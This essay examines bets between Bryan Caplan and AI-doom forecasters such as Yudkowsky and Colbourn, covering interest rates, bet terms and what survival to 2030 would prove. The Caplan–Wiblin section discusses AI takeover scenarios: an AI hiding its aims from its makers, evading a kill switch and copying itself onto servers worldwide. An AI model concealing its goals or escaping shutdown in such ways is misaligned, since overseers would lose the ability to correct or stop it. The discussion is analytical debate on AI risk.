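In 2007 Yudkowsky hoped that a market in bets of this kind would produce an expected date for the apocalypse. Robin Hanson's objection about interest rates applies to that hope in particular. He explained that an interest rate reflects both when people prefer to have things and whether they believe they will have to keep their promises, and he thought the two were very hard to separate. Another reader gave the example of an old hedonist who expects to die soon, cares nothing for his heirs, and so would gladly take money now and owe it later, whatever he thought about the end of the world.

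Yudkowsky suggested that people thinking about superintelligent machines might settle on a different rate. Hanson replied that nobody could ensure that traders were considering that topic, since they would think about whatever seemed most relevant to the price.

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues argued that ordinary bond markets reflect expectations about AI. People who expect to die soon or become much richer soon have little reason to save, so either expectation should push real interest rates up. In their baseline model, a jump in economic growth from 2 to 30 percent a year would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. Actual rates were far lower, and they inferred that markets did not expect AI to cause either outcome within thirty years. A high rate would not have solved Hanson's problem, because it could have reflected an expectation of either doom or riches.

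Yudkowsky objected in the comments on their post. He accepted that if an all-knowing being told you the world would end in 2030, you should stop saving for retirement, but he denied that you could profit from the knowledge in the market. Traders who see something early profit when others come to agree with them, and he expected no such moment before an AI killed everyone. An approaching asteroid would be different, since people could agree in advance that it was coming. A bond trader who predicts death by AI loses either way: "If you're right, you're dead and not paid", and if you're wrong, you lose your job.

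One reply compared the case to an undervalued share. An investor who sells bonds short, a way of borrowing, profits if the market later comes to share his fear. If it never does and he is right about doom, he has still had a cheap loan that he will not have to repay. This is correct, and it describes what Yudkowsky got from Caplan. But the loan only lets the investor spend more before the end. He cannot reinvest that gain year after year until his trades are large enough to move prices, and a few thousand people spending more will not change the interest rate of a large economy. Yudkowsky can therefore consistently hold that market prices reveal little about doom and still accept $100 from Caplan.

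### Trust, small stakes and reputation

If interest rates and beliefs about doom do not settle who should take the bet, the next consideration is trust that it will be paid. A commenter called Sam told Caplan that he had left out the risk that Yudkowsky would not pay, and that this risk was connected to Yudkowsky's belief in the danger. Ted Sanders thought the bet's value depended mostly on whether both men, or their estates, would remember to settle it.

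Caplan could accept a large risk that Yudkowsky would not pay. At a real rate of 1.6 percent, $100 in government bonds becomes $123 in thirteen years, so the promise of $200 is the better investment if Yudkowsky is at least 61 percent likely to pay in a world that survives. The main belief the bet required of Caplan was that Yudkowsky was reliable enough. An outsider who saw only the price could not tell whether the extra interest made up for possible default or reflected the best terms Caplan could find.

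The small stake is another weakness. Silas Barta mocked the two men for proving their sincerity about the weightiest matters of the day with "trivial sums of money relative to my income". A hundred dollars over thirteen years is under eight dollars a year, and no one would change their mind about human extinction for that. A larger stake would give a better incentive, but it would also make default more likely and force the pessimist to think about collateral.

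Both men probably value their reputations more than the cash, and the reputational stakes favor Caplan. If humanity survives to 2030, Caplan adds a famous win to his record, and Yudkowsky is known for losing a bet on the end of the world. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to credit him, except perhaps a few survivors underground. One LessWrong member imagined a hundred possible worlds, 55 of which end by 2030. Only Caplan gains prestige, in the 45 worlds that survive, even though doom was the more likely outcome.

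A pessimist might accept a loss of credibility after 2030 in exchange for publicity in the years when he thinks it could still help. Colbourn described his own motive in much the same way, and a critic in the discussion of Grilo's bet answered that bets made for publicity are a worse guide to what people believe. The criticism also applies to Yudkowsky's bet if Sumner was right that Yudkowsky hoped to publicize the danger. Refusing to bet is no clearer a sign of what someone believes, since a pessimist who cares about his reputation has a good reason to refuse however afraid he is.

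### What survival would prove

The bet's outcome is better evidence than its terms, but how strong it is depends on what the loser had predicted. Suppose a forecaster gave doom before 2030 a probability of *p* and a skeptic gave it practically none. The forecaster then expected survival with probability 1 − *p* and the skeptic with probability nearly 1, so by Bayes's rule, survival multiplies the odds against the forecaster by about 1/(1 − *p*). That is a factor of 1.1 for a forecaster who said 10 percent, 2 for 50 percent, and 10 for 90 percent.

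If humanity survives to 2030, a reader who had thought the skeptic and the 10 percent forecaster equally likely to be right would favor the skeptic by about 53 to 47. Against the 50 percent forecaster, the odds would be about 67 to 33. Yudkowsky gave no probability when he made the bet, so nobody can calculate how much losing it should count against what he believed in 2017.

Survival until 2030 would also be weak evidence about the years after it. In 2016 Yudkowsky named a planning horizon that ran from 2024 to 2056. A forecaster who was 90 percent sure that AI would end the world in that period, and who spread that probability evenly over the years, would put 17 percent on the six years before the bet's deadline. If the world survived them and he learned nothing else, he should lower his estimate for the remaining 26 years from 90 percent to 88.

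Survival to 2030 will be less informative than whether anyone has built an AGI by then and what followed. If nobody has built one, Yudkowsky's account of what an AGI would do will remain untested. If people have lived alongside AGIs for several years, that will be strong evidence against his account, since he said that two such years would leave him "pretty shocked". Caplan collects the same $200, adjusted for inflation, in both cases.

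## The argument and the new bets as AI improved, 2022 to 2026

When Caplan took the bet in 2017, he was skeptical of both AI's abilities and its dangers. He later told 80,000 Hours that until about 2022 he considered it "total vaporware", meaning software that people announce and never deliver. Programs that won at chess and Go did not impress him, and he told friends to let him know when one was good at Dungeons & Dragons. In 2023 he changed his mind about AI's abilities, but not about whether it will kill everyone.

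### The exam bet

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his latest labor economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students, and Caplan concluded that enthusiasts were showing off only its best work. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, saw the same D as amazing progress. He explained in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier a computer could rarely produce even a coherent answer to an economics question. He challenged Caplan to a bet.

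Caplan (2023) published the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one try at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. If it earns at least an A- on five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. If not, Barnett owes Caplan $500, which Barnett paid in advance. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam is flawed or a grade is unfair.

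Caplan based his case on his estimate that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of expectations, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like "a mass hysteria". A reader replied that someone who applies this rule will always predict failure, be right 95 percent of the time, and miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, within two months. Barnett graded its answers to the same exam at 66, an A. Caplan, in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He wondered whether GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam, though knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not. To check,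 he gave it a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. Caplan (2023), in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, wrote "This is the real deal" after GPT-4 got the top score, 74 out of 90.

Caplan did not concede the bet, because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. If he loses, this bet about AI may be his first public loss. Barnett counted 24 straight wins for Caplan at the start of 2023, and the streak was still intact after Caplan made another bet, on AI and economic growth. One of his readers expects a bet on global temperatures to end it. Yudkowsky had joked about exploiting Caplan's luck with bets.

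The jump from a D to an A on the exam in three months gave Caplan some reason to take doom more seriously, because it made rapid capability gain, the premise he had rejected in 2016, more believable. But people at OpenAI built the better model, whereas Yudkowsky feared an AI that would leave everyone else behind. The result casts more doubt on Caplan's method, since he had used a base rate to dismiss a claim about AI, much as he does with doom, and had been wrong almost at once. A 95 percent base rate does allow for one exception in twenty, however, and Caplan called GPT-4 such an exception.

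His revision also had limits. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, which describes the further bet, Caplan predicted that AI would be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year through 2044 was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to quadruple in twenty years. At these odds, Karnofsky's side has an expected profit for anyone who puts the combined chance of the two extremes above one in six. Both men could survive a halving of world output, so this bet can pay out after a catastrophe without either of them prepaying.

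### Which past cases to count

Later in 2023 Caplan defended his views on AI to Rob Wiblin, the head of research at 80,000 Hours. Wiblin thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would go very badly over the next forty years. Most of his worry came from other risks from AI than superintelligence and misalignment, so he set those two aside. They therefore said little about the danger that Caplan and Yudkowsky had bet on.

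Caplan began by pointing out that people have often predicted the end of humanity. "They've never been right," he said. He admitted that someone could pick a different base rate, such as the average number of people killed by each new technology that can serve as a weapon, and get a much more worrying answer. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander with naming this problem "base rate ping pong". Each person can answer the other's base rate with a different one, so citing them doesn't settle the argument.

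Caplan called this nihilism. He compared it to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from past experience. Every observation fits many generalizations, and a person who refuses to call any of them more reasonable than the rest cannot learn from experience. Good forecasters rely on base rates, so anyone who admires their results has to accept that some base rates are better than others.

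This is a good answer to someone who rejects all base rates, but Wiblin did not do that. He agreed that some reference classes fit better than others, and proposed listing the five or ten that fit best, then taking an average or a median. A forecaster would start from that result and adjust it using what is known about the technology itself.

Pooling even two reference classes has a large effect. The ordinary average of the two earlier results from Laplace's rule, 1/102 and 1/5, is about 10 percent. Their geometric mean, which gives more weight to the small number, is about 4 percent. Neither figure deserves much trust, but a forecaster who pools reference classes will not end up near zero unless nearly all of them give estimates near zero. To justify his confidence, Caplan therefore has to show that his class is much better than its rivals, and "never been right" does not show that.

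Wiblin offered a rival pattern from economic history. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for about a million years, with very slow growth. Farming lasted about 10,000 years and brought growth roughly ten times as fast. Industry made growth about ten times faster again, and has so far lasted only a few percent as long as farming did. On this pattern, another tenfold acceleration within a century would not be very surprising. If output now grows by about 3 percent a year, growth ten times as fast would double it in less than three years.

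Caplan replied that the information age had already been going for thirty years without much effect on measured growth. He believes that official figures have understated growth by about a percentage point a year for decades, but that falls far short of a factor of ten. He also thought it "pretty crazy" to base a prediction on so few cases, and compared it to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev's theory of long economic waves, which Caplan said rested on three observations.

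Wiblin answered the first reply by saying that computers have so far helped people work, so the number of people still limits growth, but that machines able to do nearly everything people do would remove this limit. Caplan agreed that such machines would bring massive growth, but did not expect it by 2060, if only because people control the legal system and can block new technologies. The second reply is fair, but it also applies to Caplan's own argument if only predictions about deadly technologies count. Even if Wiblin is right about growth, the economy could double every three years without humanity dying out.

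Caplan's favorite comparison was the domestication of animals. When people first tamed wolves, someone might have warned that the animals would take over after thousands of years of improvement, but people controlled the breeding and got dogs. However, no breeder ever produced a dog that was better than people at planning, so the comparison leaves out the feature that worries Yudkowsky.

### Human control and the kill switch

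Caplan's main argument, which the dogs illustrate, is that people will build AI for their own purposes and keep the power to change it. He put the chance of machines existing by 2060 whose goals their makers could not edit at under 1 percent, reasoning that nobody wants to build them. He gave the example of the computer game *Civilization II*, where the computer-controlled players try to win but anyone can open the settings and change those players' goals. He called this kind of freedom "pseudo-autonomy".

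Wiblin replied that competition will push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, since an AI that acts by itself is faster and more profitable. Caplan thought pseudo-autonomy would bring almost all the same benefits.

That may be true, but being able to edit a machine's goals helps only if someone notices that they need editing, and Caplan had agreed in 2016 that a dangerous AI would hide its aims. A game designer also writes the computer players' goals directly, while the makers of a language model train it on examples and then have to find out how it behaves.

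Caplan's last resort was the kill switch. He asked when people had ever built a machine that nobody could turn off. Wiblin called this a weak argument, because an AI could break into servers around the world and copy itself onto them, whether for its own reasons or on a person's instructions. Caplan had already accepted that by 2035 an AI might be able to do this and hide for months, "if nothing else changes". But he expected AI to improve computer defenses too, and had no strong view about whether attack or defense would improve faster. If attackers had the advantage for a decade, he said, it would be "a big deal", probably with starvation while society adjusted.

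Caplan was surer that intelligence has limits. He said the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, and that good advice alone would not let someone build a nuclear bomb from what is for sale in his hometown. Economists describe production as a combination of inputs that can only partly replace one another, and Caplan applied this to man-made germs. Making them takes laboratories and materials as well as ideas, so he thought AI might double a risk that he considered low to begin with. Wiblin worried that if the job now needs a thousand biologists, and AI reduces that to a hundred and later to ten, many more groups could attempt it.

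Wiblin agreed that intelligence has limits, but relayed Karnofsky's argument that AIs no smarter than people could still outnumber them. The human population grows by about 1 percent a year and a child takes fifteen or twenty years to become useful, while anyone with enough hardware can copy a program at once. Caplan was not persuaded. He said that machines already outnumber him and they all do what people designed them to do.

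Wiblin observed that Caplan had two separate defenses: machines could not take over, and they would not want to. Losing either one would not worry Caplan much. Two defenses are much safer than one if they fail independently, but an AI able to hide its aims from its makers would also be better at evading a shutdown. When Robin Hanson asked whether people would still be in charge in a million years, Caplan conceded that one would have to be "real cocky" to predict that.

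### The charge of crying wolf

As AI improved, more people repeated Caplan's argument from failed predictions. In early 2025 an advocate of AI safety tested it by looking up the technologies that skeptics often mention. Victorian doctors feared that trains would drive passengers mad, and New York's overhead electric wires did kill people, but the advocate found no credible warning that either would end the world. A few laymen thought that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, and physicists explained why it would not. With AI, some of the most cited experts are giving the warning. If the advocate is right, the claim that predictions of doom have "never been right" is based on very few serious predictions.

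The same advocate also asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody supplied one that met the standard, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic. The replies included calls to regulate models that turned out to be harmless. People who hear many such calls will understandably discount the next one, even though a call to regulate is not a prediction of disaster. The advocate accepted that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years, by about 2035.

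In the autumn of 2025, someone else made a similar defense of doomsayers. A critic objected that a few chosen examples prove nothing either way, and that only an unbiased sample of predictions could settle the question. The critic is right, and the objection counts against both sides, because Caplan's five forces and Bailey's four failed prophecies are not an unbiased sample either.

R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, a September 2026 opinion piece by Marc Hyden, compares fear of AI to the Mayan calendar, which supposedly predicted that time would end on December 21, 2012, and to a forecast of apocalypse by 2023 that the climate activist Greta Thunberg "seemed" to make. These cases should count for little under Caplan's procedure, because its third step looks at past alarms about the same subject. In November, the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose account of the decline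 of war Caplan had endorsed to Wiblin, took up the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). He distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, since someone can reject predictions of extinction and still want safe machines.

### The bets with Greg Colbourn

In 2024 Greg Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Vasco Grilo, who put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, offered him a bet modeled on Caplan's. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization he names. Grilo planned to give the money to an animal charity.

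Colbourn's estimate made the bet almost fair in money terms. If the chance of doom before the deadline were 50 percent, he would expect to pay half of €20,000, the same amount PauseAI received. He thought the cumulative chance would reach 50 percent slightly after January 2028, so he expected a small loss. He accepted it because he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and because he wanted to show that he meant what he said. He was prepared to bet up to $250,000. Grilo assumed he could earn 5 percent a year after inflation on shares, so he needed to receive only 60 percent of the promised sum to come out ahead, and he expected to receive 90 percent.

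Colbourn said he would rather bet against someone who dismissed the danger than against people who broadly shared his concerns. He made such a bet in April 2026, when Caplan paid him $250. Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030, on the terms that Yudkowsky had accepted. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since 2017.

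The announcement in *Bet On It* is dated April 21 (Caplan 2026). Counting from then, the money doubles in 3.7 years, a real return of 2^(1/3.7) − 1, or about 20.6 percent a year. The return would be about 19 percent if Caplan had paid at the start of January. The table compares the three bets, using a real discount rate of 2 percent for the break-even chance of doom.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if people survive | Deadline | Real return per year | Break-even chance of doom |
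|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | About 21% | 46% |

Caplan thought the new bet was a much better deal than the old one. He added that people who expect doom should feel the same about their side, because AI had advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected, which made his defeat "even more foreseeable". That follows only if their estimate of the chance of doom has risen enough. Someone who would only just have accepted the 2017 terms, believing there was a 35 percent chance of doom within thirteen years, would have to believe there was a 46 percent chance within less than four years to accept the new ones.

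Colbourn's choice is therefore stronger evidence of his beliefs than Yudkowsky's was. A real rate of 21 percent makes the bet unattractive as an ordinary loan, and Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency for about half that. He must either think doom very likely or care about the publicity, and he says both are true.

Colbourn also fits poorly with Caplan's claim that sincere doomers would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years. He already had a loan against his cryptocurrency in 2024, but he made his bet with Grilo to help prevent the disaster. In the discussion of that bet, he put the chance of doom at about 60 percent, which left a large chance that he would survive and still owe his debts. He also thought that the willingness to grab short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger.

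### December 2026

Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to predict when a dangerous AI will arrive. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a condition but no date. If the title is right, his bet with Caplan depends on whether anyone builds a superhuman AI in the next three years.

Others have been more willing to mention the end of the decade. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest from Anthropic, a leading AI company. In a post quoted in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is almost exactly the deadline of Caplan's bet. Coxon's report of their fears deserves some weight because he had worked among them, but "could" doesn't specify a probability. Caplan had made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's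 "possibility" in 2016, and again to Wiblin about scientists who warn of what AI could do.

That month, the Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discussed whether it was still worth paying into a pension, and put the odds of humans existing in 2030 at almost 90 percent. At a discount rate of 2 percent, anyone who accepts that figure should take Caplan's side of all three bets in the table. They should also be far more frightened than Caplan is, since a 10 percent chance of extinction would mean more than 800 million expected deaths.

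Grilo's bet comes due first, at the end of 2027. The exam bet follows in January 2029, eleven months before Yudkowsky and Colbourn have to settle with Caplan.
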